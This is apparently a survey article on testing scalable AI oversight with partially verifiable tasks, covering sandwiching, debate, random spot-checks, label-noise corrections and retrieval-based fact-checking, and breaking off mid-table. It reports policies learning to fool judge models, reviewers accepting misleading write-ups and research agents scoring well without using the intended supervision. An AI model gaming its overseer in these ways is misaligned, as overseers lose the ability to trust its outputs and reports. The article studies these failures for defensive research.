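# Partially verifiable tasks as test beds for AI oversight: factual claims, forecasts and research results

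## The oversight problem and the tasks between checkable and judged

A partially verifiable task has a right answer, but the answer takes a lot of work to establish, arrives late, contains errors or is available for only some of the items. Examples include checking every claim in a long report, forecasting an election and deciding whether a published experiment would give the same result if repeated. These tasks fall between fully checkable tasks, where a program or an answer key can check answers immediately, with little effort and almost without error, and purely judged tasks, where no later fact or procedure can show who was right. AI safety researchers are interested in partially verifiable tasks because of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at the work than their supervisors.

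Developers supervise AI models mainly by scoring their outputs. A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it generates many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For school arithmetic, the score can come from an answer key, but a summary of a legal dispute has no key, so a person, or another model standing in for a person, has to judge how good it is. Developers also need a way to recognise good answers when they evaluate a system, for example to find out whether it gives sound medical advice.

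The *policy* is the AI system being judged. The *overseer* is the person, weaker model or combination of the two that judges the policy's output without access to the correct answer. *Ground truth* is that answer, which the experimenter uses at the end to score both the policy and the overseer.

An overseer's mistakes matter more in training than a reviewer's do elsewhere, because the policy learns from them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model with a careless evaluator might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found this in a small experiment that trained two small language models on grade-school maths problems. The reward came from a larger "judge" model that saw each solution but no reference answer. In one pairing, the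 share of answers to fresh problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted errors were fluent. In one, from a pairing with a stronger judge, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it.

### The capability gap

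The capability gap is how much better the policy is than the overseer at a given task. The overseer's accuracy will probably fall as the gap widens, for two reasons. An overseer that cannot solve a problem has no answer of its own to compare with the policy's, and a more capable policy may make errors that are harder to see.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Fifteen language models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then checked the solutions of all the others. Most checkers recognised correct solutions well, whichever model had written them. But one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every solver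 had produced at least one wrong solution, so the drop does not simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves in obvious ways, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A model's written justifications do not necessarily help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on how well their justifications did this. The most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest, and the difference lay mainly in the justifications for their incorrect answers.

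Some of this effect is a matter of calibration. Many automated judges are reward models, which score each answer, and the user sets the score needed to pass. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version, for 16 of 19 reward models. The difference disappeared when the researchers reset the threshold so that correct answers from the two models passed equally often. This correction requires a set of answers already known to be correct, which nobody has for a purely judged task.

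It is also unclear how much oversight fails because of the gap between overseer and model, and how much because the overseer itself is weak. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang found that the policy fooled the judge less deeply where the judge was better at telling right from wrong at the outset (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its margin of error included zero. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one of them covered the case that matters most, in which the policy is larger than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set models of different strength against each other in four adversarial games and fitted the chance of successful oversight as a function of both sides' ability. Success fell as the gap grew, but the games differed so much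 that a curve fitted to one would predict another poorly.

People who work with these systems disagree about how far the problem has already arrived. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that people could still read and understand what the models of the time were doing, and that AI help was useful mainly because there was so much to read. A few months later, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reported nearly the opposite. On harder and less checkable projects, the apparent quality of outputs was improving faster than their actual quality. Separate AI reviewers helped, but some of them accepted misleading write-ups even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Both accounts rest on experience with particular kinds of work, and neither scored the overseers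 against ground truth. Settling the disagreement requires tasks where such scoring is possible.

### Helping the overseer, and testing the help

If the overseer is too weak to judge the policy's output alone, AI systems can help. Assisted oversight covers any such arrangement, whether the overseer is a person or a weaker model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposals, including debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own work.

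Critique is the simplest illustration of why assistance might work. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised a short story as being set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. A reader has to read the story closely to find this flaw, but can confirm it by glancing at the last line, where the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The approach depends on the help being easier to judge than the original work.

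To find out whether a model can give such help, Saunders and colleagues proposed comparing three of its abilities: generation (producing a good answer), discrimination (telling a good answer from a bad one) and critique (explaining a flaw so that a person sees it). They put all three on one scale using best-of-N selection, which means drawing N candidate answers and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. Generation is the average quality of a single answer. Discrimination is the quality of the answer the model rates higher out of two. To measure critique, the model criticises two answers, and the score is the quality of the one whose flaws a person finds less serious.

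The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a system recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. One measure of it is the amount by which discrimination exceeds generation, which varies with the task where researchers have measured it. The gap between discrimination and critique matters more for human oversight. If a model can detect a bad answer but cannot show what is wrong with it, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the model's verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

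Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry has limits. A question about how to deal with climate change may break down into questions about economics, which may in turn depend on forecasts of climate change, so no step is easier to judge than the one before. Their main task, summarising a passage, also had no objective test of quality. A misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a sound critique of a poor one. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, so the researchers knew the intended flaws in those, and readers with AI help found them 50% more often than readers without it. For the other summaries, the researchers had to rely on people's judgement of which flaws were real.

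Sandwiching supplies the missing standard. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The less capable group uses whatever tools it likes to try to get the model to give the judgements the experts would have made. The experts stay out until the end, when they score the result. Cotra's leading example was medical advice, with laypeople as the less capable group and doctors as the experts.

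Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so that answer keys could replace the experts. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read and answer. On the exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with a chat assistant, whose own best score was 66%. On the story questions, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, whose own best score was 67%. The rise in an overseer's accuracy with AI help, called the *assistance uplift*, was 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% for the exams and 94% for the stories.

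These numbers come from eight people and 100 questions in each condition, and participants saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Their confidence also poorly predicted their accuracy. The assisted group's combined vote was right on 81% of the exam questions where it was as confident as the scale allowed.

Sandwiching works only while someone better than the model is available to do the scoring. Cotra raised this problem herself, asking who would check that a model was doing its best if it became better than every human at, say, picking stocks. She guessed that methods that had worked with experts present would have a good chance of still working without them. Her example also suggests another solution, since people can check how the stocks performed a year later even if they are worse than the model at picking them. When later events reveal the right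 answer, one can score an overseer and a policy that both surpass any available expert.

### What makes truth available

How readily a task yields its truth has become a central question in AI training too. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed as a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He named five properties that make a task suitable:

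- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- one can rank several solutions to the same problem, rather than only pass or fail them.

A sudoku puzzle takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Wei also gave examples where checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone can invent in a sentence would take years to test. Current training practice fits the rule. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training environments for AI agents, noted that most methods for matching task difficulty to an agent's ability work only on verifiable tasks or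 need people to step in.

Training a policy requires thousands of scores, available immediately. An experimenter who only wants to know how often an overseer is right can manage with a few hundred items, pay once to establish the truth about them, and wait for the results. Wei observed that preparation can change how checkable a task is, such as by writing an answer key or software tests in advance, and most oversight experiments rely on such preparation. A task's suitability for these experiments depends on four things: the cost of establishing the truth for one item, the delay before it is available, the noise in it, and the share of items for which it can be obtained at all.

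*Label noise*, meaning errors in what an experiment treats as ground truth, is easy to underestimate and can occur even where a clean answer exists. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers (false positives) and rejected 16.2% of correct ones (false negatives) on a standard set of maths problems. Another model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An experimenter who used either model's verdicts as ground truth would penalise overseers for some correct judgments.

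These four properties presuppose that there is a truth to be had. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats that question mathematically. Let $X$ be what the model sees and $Y$ the correct output. $H(Y)$ measures the total uncertainty about the output, and $I(X;Y)$ the part of it that seeing $X$ removes. The ratio $R^* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)$ is then a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, however large. The shortfall has two parts:

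$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here $\delta_r$ is uncertainty that more information, such as a medical test, could remove. $\delta_u$ is uncertainty that has no determinate answer, because the right output depends on taste or on the reader. Majumdar calls a task *fully verifiable* if both terms are zero, as in formal proof. It is *ideally verifiable* if only $\delta_r$ is above zero, as in factual questions or diagnosis, and *unverifiable* if $\delta_u$ is above zero, as in creative writing.

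The scheme separates questions that lack information from questions that lack an answer, but it ignores the resources and time needed to find an answer, so a fact that takes a minute to look up falls into the same class as one that takes a clinical trial to establish. Forecasts also fit the scheme awkwardly. The decisive information does not exist when the question is asked, but the answer does not depend on taste, and everyone will know it in, say, six months. For tests of oversight, it is therefore more useful to ask what resources are needed to find the answer and when it will be available. Five tasks compare roughly as follows.

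| Task | Cost per item | Delay | Noise | Share of items covered | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Almost nothing once the proof is in a computer-checkable language | Usually seconds to hours | Almost none, provided the formal statement means what people intended | All | Fully checkable |
| Claim in a research report | Minutes to hours of careful reading | None beyond the work itself | Moderate: sources conflict and checkers disagree | Most, except claims without accessible evidence | Partially verifiable |
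| Six-month forecast | Low | Six months | Low, apart from disputes over wording | All questions with a clear outcome | Partially verifiable |
| Replication of a study | High, from days of computing to months of laboratory work | Weeks to years | Considerable: the replication may itself be at fault | Few | Partially verifiable |
| Merit of a research agenda | No procedure at any price | Open-ended | Nothing to measure it against | None | Purely judged |

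The three tasks in the middle are difficult to check in different ways, which is useful to experimenters. Checking a claim in a report takes work but can be done straight away. Checking a forecast takes little work, but someone has to wait for the outcome, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, since an event given a 30% chance may well happen. Replicating a research result takes both work and time. The items that people manage to check are also seldom a random sample. If they are the easier ones, an overseer's score on them will overstate how well the overseer does overall.

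### From the middle cases to the last

Oversight is most needed and least testable for the tasks in the bottom row of the table. Whether a research agenda was good depends in part on what the same people would have found if they had worked on something else. No later event reveals that, so an overseer could be wrong about agendas for years without finding out. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts the steering of research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

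Formal proofs are a doubtful guide to such cases, because a proof checker removes the need for judgement. Someone who assesses an agenda has to weigh conflicting sources, decide which experts to believe and notice what a persuasive text leaves out. Checking a report, assessing a forecast and guessing whether a study will replicate require much the same work, but the overseer eventually gets a score. If AI help makes overseers more accurate on all three tasks, and continues to do so as the correct answers become more expensive to obtain, slower to arrive and noisier, that would be some reason to expect it to help with agendas too. If the benefit shrinks along the way, or if overseers grow more confident without becoming more accurate, experimenters would have a warning that they might never have got from tests on mathematics alone.

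It is still unclear how far evidence from tasks where the truth is slow or expensive to establish, or only partly available, can support conclusions about purely judged tasks, where the truth never becomes available. The inference could fail because the most important errors in purely judged tasks may be ones that no later check could find.

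## How an oversight experiment uses truth that is hidden, costly or late

In an oversight experiment, an overseer gives verdicts without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers then compare the verdicts with those answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a simple form of this design on two fully checkable tasks: 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers held back the software tests for the programs and the correct grids for the puzzles. A stronger model, the policy, then answered each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

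The judge did this with different amounts of help. In one condition, it was given only the problem and the answer. In another, called consultancy, the policy also argued for its answer. The debate condition added a critic, running on the stronger model, which read the answer, decided whether it was correct, and argued its own case. The researchers then used the hidden tests to find out which answers, and therefore which verdicts, were correct. They repeated the experiment with five pairs of models.

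The steps follow the same order when the truth is costly or late, but some need more care. The experimenter has to choose items whose truth someone will eventually be able to establish, and record the overseer's verdicts before then. If people establish the truth, for example by checking claims against sources, they should not see the verdicts, because they may be swayed towards agreeing with them.

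### What to hide

*Leakage* means that information about the answer reaches the policy or the overseer when it should not. A policy's training data may have included the answers to an old exam. An overseer can learn from seeing the answers to earlier questions, as participants could in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Information can also leak through the experimenters. Bowman and colleagues described this kind of research as a loop in which researchers try an oversight method, check its score, revise it and try again. After enough rounds the method may suit only those particular items, so the final test needs items that nobody has used before.

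Hiding the evidence from the judge differs from hiding the answer. In some well-known debate experiments, only the debaters could read a story. Debate helped the judge, but it helped less when the judge could read the story too. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters passing on quotations rather than from better checking. In their own experiments, judges saw the whole problem and the whole answer. An experimenter can also create a capability gap by giving tools only to the policy, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) did with a calculator. A gap in ability is a better model than a gap in information for testing whether a weaker overseer can judge work that it can see.

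### Scoring the overseer

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead when most answers are correct. If a policy solves 74% of the problems, a judge that accepts every answer is 74% accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The judge that accepts every answer has an F1 score of 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.42.

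Written as a formula, the assistance uplift is

$$U = A_{\text{assisted}} - A_{\text{alone}}$$

The same subtraction works with macro-F1, and with any baseline in place of "alone", if the experimenter states which baseline was used. Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy to find out what the critic added. The table orders their five model pairs by capability gap, measured as the difference between the shares of problems the two models solved on their own.

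| Task | Policy and overseer | Policy alone | Overseer alone | Gap (points) | Change in macro-F1 from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
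| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate helped only one of them, so the size of the gap does not explain these results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them. Both conditions were missing in those pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs is a very small sample.

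Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for its mistake.

The policy, the overseer and sometimes the task all change from row to row, so the table can't be read as a curve of accuracy against the capability gap. To draw that curve, an experimenter would keep the overseer and the items fixed and use increasingly strong policies. The share of correct answers would still differ between policies, which is another reason to prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy.

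### Scoring the reward for honesty

An overseer can also achieve a high uplift by learning to trust a policy that happens to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, an arrangement in which the policy picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be highly accurate. But the judge would still believe the policy if it started to lie.

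Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much better the policy does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs each question twice. In one run the policy argues for the true answer, and $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the policy argues for a false answer, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. The score is

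$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

If the judge believes a truthful policy with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero, however accurate the judge is. In a debate where two identical models speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score depends only on how much the judge believes the true answer. It then carries the same information as ordinary judge scores.

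Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2 and avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. The judge working alone scored 1.24, and debate scored 1.37 to 1.42. Consultancy, this time with the judge able to question the policy, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Talking with a single persuasive model apparently made this judge much easier to mislead.

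Besides relying on a small sample and a single judge, the measure tests a policy that argues for a falsehood because the experimenter tells it to. A model that lies for its own reasons might do so differently. The experimenter also has to know the truth in advance to assign the sides, so the measure can't be used on an open forecast unless every question is run both ways and scored after the outcome is known. The researchers warn that oversight methods might do well in such tests only because the tests use subjects where ground truth is available.

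### A common scale for policy and overseer

Engels and colleagues built the capability gap into the measure itself. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind of rating that chess players have: $E_G$ for its skill as an overseer and $E_H$ for its skill at defeating oversight. The probability that the overseer succeeds is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The overseer succeeds half the time when the ratings are equal, and one time in eleven when its rating is 400 points lower. Two ratings are necessary because a model may be good at deceiving but only average at catching deception. The researchers plotted both ratings against a measure of general ability from a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

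Their debate game ran for three rounds, and the judge could not see any source text. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that more capable debaters are no better at fooling judges. But we would also expect flat ratings when two equally persuasive debaters argue opposite sides. The ratings are based on only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judges' ratings hardly rose either.

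The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. This estimate assumes the best available chain of intermediate overseers, each judging a slightly stronger model. As the gap widens, the estimate falls towards 50%, the rate a judge would achieve by guessing at random.

### Scoring what a policy learns from the overseer

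An experimenter may care less about the verdicts than about what a policy learns from them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2023, the *performance gap recovered*, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out as follows:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the accuracy of the weaker model, the supervisor. "Weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of a stronger model trained on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The "strong ceiling" is the accuracy of the same stronger model trained on the true labels. If the three are 60%, 75% and 90%, the stronger model has recovered half of the gap between the weak accuracy and the strong ceiling.

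In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the measure to score AI agents that did the research themselves. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, with a very small language model supervising a larger one. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

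On two other tasks, agents found ways to score well without using the supervisor. In maths, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. A high score therefore shows that the stronger model did well, but the experimenter still has to check whether supervision was the reason. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

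Performance gap recovered also requires far more true labels than the other measures, because measuring the ceiling takes enough of them to train a model. Collecting that many is feasible for school maths but hardly conceivable when the labels come from replicating laboratory experiments.

### Checking a random sample

When establishing the truth is expensive, the experimenter can collect verdicts on many items and check only some of them. If the experimenter picks those items at random and nobody knows in advance which they are, the overseer has a reason to take equal care over every item, and its accuracy on the checked items is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on all of them. The estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the number of items checked. With a true accuracy of 80% and 100 checked items, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points,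 whether the full set contains 1,000 items or 100,000.

A small experiment in 2019 on Foretold, an online prediction platform, tried random checking on historical research. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for testing the claims in non-fiction books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than that of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of each claim's accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and their pay depended partly on how close they came. She researched only eight of the ten claims, chosen at random after the forecasters had made their predictions.

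The organisers used a logarithmic score, in which zero is perfect. The combined prediction of 19 forecasters, most of them already interested in forecasting, averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that turns out to be true. A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates. That is roughly the score for giving 5% to something that turns out to be true.

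The organisers also calculated a benefit–cost ratio. They took the information gained from the forecasters as a share of what Van Nostrand's own research provided, and divided it by the forecasters' cost as a share of hers. The ratio was about 0.73 for the experienced group, who cost about 20% more per claim than she did. At those prices, using them on a longer list of claims would have saved her time but not money. The ratio was negative for the paid workers because their predictions of her average verdict were worse than her first estimates.

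These numbers come from one researcher, one book and eight verdicts, so it would be unwise to rely on them. The organisers added the second group after the first had finished, and its members did not know whose verdicts they were predicting. Van Nostrand also saw the sources that forecasters had found, though not their probabilities or opinions, before she reached her verdicts, so the forecasters may have helped to produce the conclusions they were predicting. Because the experiment used her judgement as the standard, it shows that some people could predict a careful researcher's verdicts, and the value of that result depends on how reliable she is.

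### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can establish the truth about an item. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a policy's accuracy from such answers alone.

Suppose that each question has $K$ options and that each option belongs to the field of one expert. The experimenter picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that expert's field. If the expert says no, that option is ruled out. Let $A$ be the policy's true accuracy and $q$ the share of these questions on which the policy avoided the ruled-out option. A policy that chose the right answer always avoids it. A policy that chose a wrong answer hits it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the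 ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. So

$$q = 1 - \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a policy that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Rejections give less precise estimates than the same number of full answers. Matching the precision of $n$ full answers takes $\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$ rejections, which is nearly four per full answer with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. In the tests, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% on a general knowledge exam graded with the full answer key. Estimates from 300 rejections averaged 77.0%, but varied by about 12 points across repeated samples. Combining rejections with a smaller number of full answers reduced the variation to less than 2 points. On a set of Japanese financial reports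 with 16 possible industries, estimates from rejections alone were too unstable to be of much use.

Yin and colleagues produced all these rejections from existing answer keys, so no heart specialist or financial analyst took part. Real experts would sometimes wrongly reject the right answer, and their fields would overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it could suit a diagnosis or a software fault that must lie in one of several components, but not a long report.

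### When the truth contains errors

So far the truth, once obtained, has been correct. In practice an answer key may have mistakes in it, and experts often disagree. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement of up to 25% between experts in some medical research. The effect on an overseer's score is easy to work out for a yes/no task. Let $a$ be the overseer's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose for now that the two make their errors independently. The overseer agrees with the label in two cases: when both are right, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, and when both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-a)e$. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer. So

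$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an overseer with a true accuracy of 0.90 appears to have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 appears to have 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Even a perfect overseer would appear to be right only 90% of the time. The better overseer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. In general, noise of this kind at rate $e$ multiplies any difference in accuracy, including the assistance uplift, by $1-2e$. A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance, and in this example an experimenter would need slightly more than twice as many items to detect it with the same confidence.

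If the experimenter knows $e$, the formula can be turned round:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1-2e}$$

This recovers 0.90 from 0.82 and 0.80 from 0.74.

Real label-makers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. The literature on AI judges deals with this case, because many developers use a judge's verdicts as labels when they measure how accurate a policy is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. Let $\theta$ be the policy's true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

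$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The second equation is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would make a policy that is right 50% of the time appear to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appear to be right 84% of the time. Because raw scores overstate the accuracy of weak policies and understate that of strong ones, a plot of them would make progress look slower than it is.

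The correction depends on the judge's error rates, which the experimenter estimates from a sample of answers with known truth. These rates can differ between policies, so using one estimate for all of them can give wrong results. The correction's denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a judge that cannot do so at all and 1 for a perfect one. Fiedler found that, on biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, a corrected comparison on biology questions ranked the better model as the worse one with high confidence. This is a particular risk in experiments on the capability gap. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers missed far more of the errors that stronger models made, so error rates measured on a weak policy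 may be quite wrong for a strong one.

### Errors that the overseer shares

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the derivation. Let $r$ be the probability that the label and the overseer are both wrong about the same item. The overseer and the label then agree with probability

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a - e + 2r$$

If the errors are independent, $r = (1-a)e$, which gives the earlier formula. But if the overseer is wrong on every mislabelled item, as well as on some others, then $r = e$ and observed accuracy is $a + e$. With 10% of labels wrong, an overseer with a true accuracy of 0.80 then has an observed accuracy of 0.90, which is higher than the 0.82 observed for an overseer with a true accuracy of 0.90 and independent errors. The correction moves the first overseer's score even further from its true accuracy, from 0.90 to (0.90 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.

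By the formula, noise inflates the score whenever $r$ is greater than $e/2$. This happens when the overseer is wrong about more than half of the wrongly labelled items, even if it is right about the rest of them.

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated a new test with an accuracy of 0.80 and a reference test with an accuracy of 0.90, with moderately correlated errors (a covariance of 0.05). By the formula above, the new test would appear to have an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.74 if the errors were independent. All the correction methods it compared performed poorly when errors were correlated. In Foody's simulations, errors in the reference data could raise or lower a classifier's apparent quality, and a classifier no better than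 a coin toss could score highly.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If an experiment uses one language model to make the labels and another as the overseer, the two are likely to share errors, so the experiment will probably overstate the overseer's accuracy, possibly by more as both models improve.

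Human labels are open to the same objection. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace a labeller's errors to the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Asking more people tends to average out the effects of tiredness and individual habits, but it does little to correct errors on items that mislead almost everyone. Those items are likely to mislead the overseer too.

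An experimenter can look for errors shared by the overseer and the label by checking some items again with a different and probably more expensive method. Researchers naturally re-examine disagreements, but the sample also has to include items on which the overseer and the label agreed, because a shared error looks like agreement. It also matters who does the second check. In the Foretold experiment, Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims and found that her verdicts held up. This is evidence that she was consistent, but it could not reveal a mistake she would make every time.

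The risk that an experiment's ground truth shares the overseer's errors depends on where that truth comes from. A fact-checker who works from the same sources as the overseer can misread them in the same way. An election result doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the evidence.

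## How retrieval establishes whether a long answer is true

A long answer from a language model may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful. Researchers search for documents, a step called retrieval, and check each statement against them. An oversight experiment can use the resulting labels as ground truth only if they are more reliable than the overseer's own verdicts.

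### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose that in 2026 a user asks about the Alder Bridge in Eldmouth, an invented town, and a model gives this answer:

> The Alder Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Clara Voss, who also designed the harbour lighthouse. About 40,000 vehicles cross it every day, and it survived the flood of 1938 undamaged. It is the most beautiful bridge in the region. Steel is an alloy of iron and carbon.

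An automated checker, usually another language model, splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. It drops the sentence about beauty because it is an opinion. It also adds the context each claim needs, since "it survived the flood" could refer to any bridge when read outside the paragraph. It then searches for each claim, compares the claim with the results and assigns a label.

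| Claim with its context restored | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge in Eldmouth opened in 1931. | The town archive gives the same year. | Supported |
| Clara Voss designed the Alder Bridge. | A newspaper from 1930 names her as the designer. | Supported |
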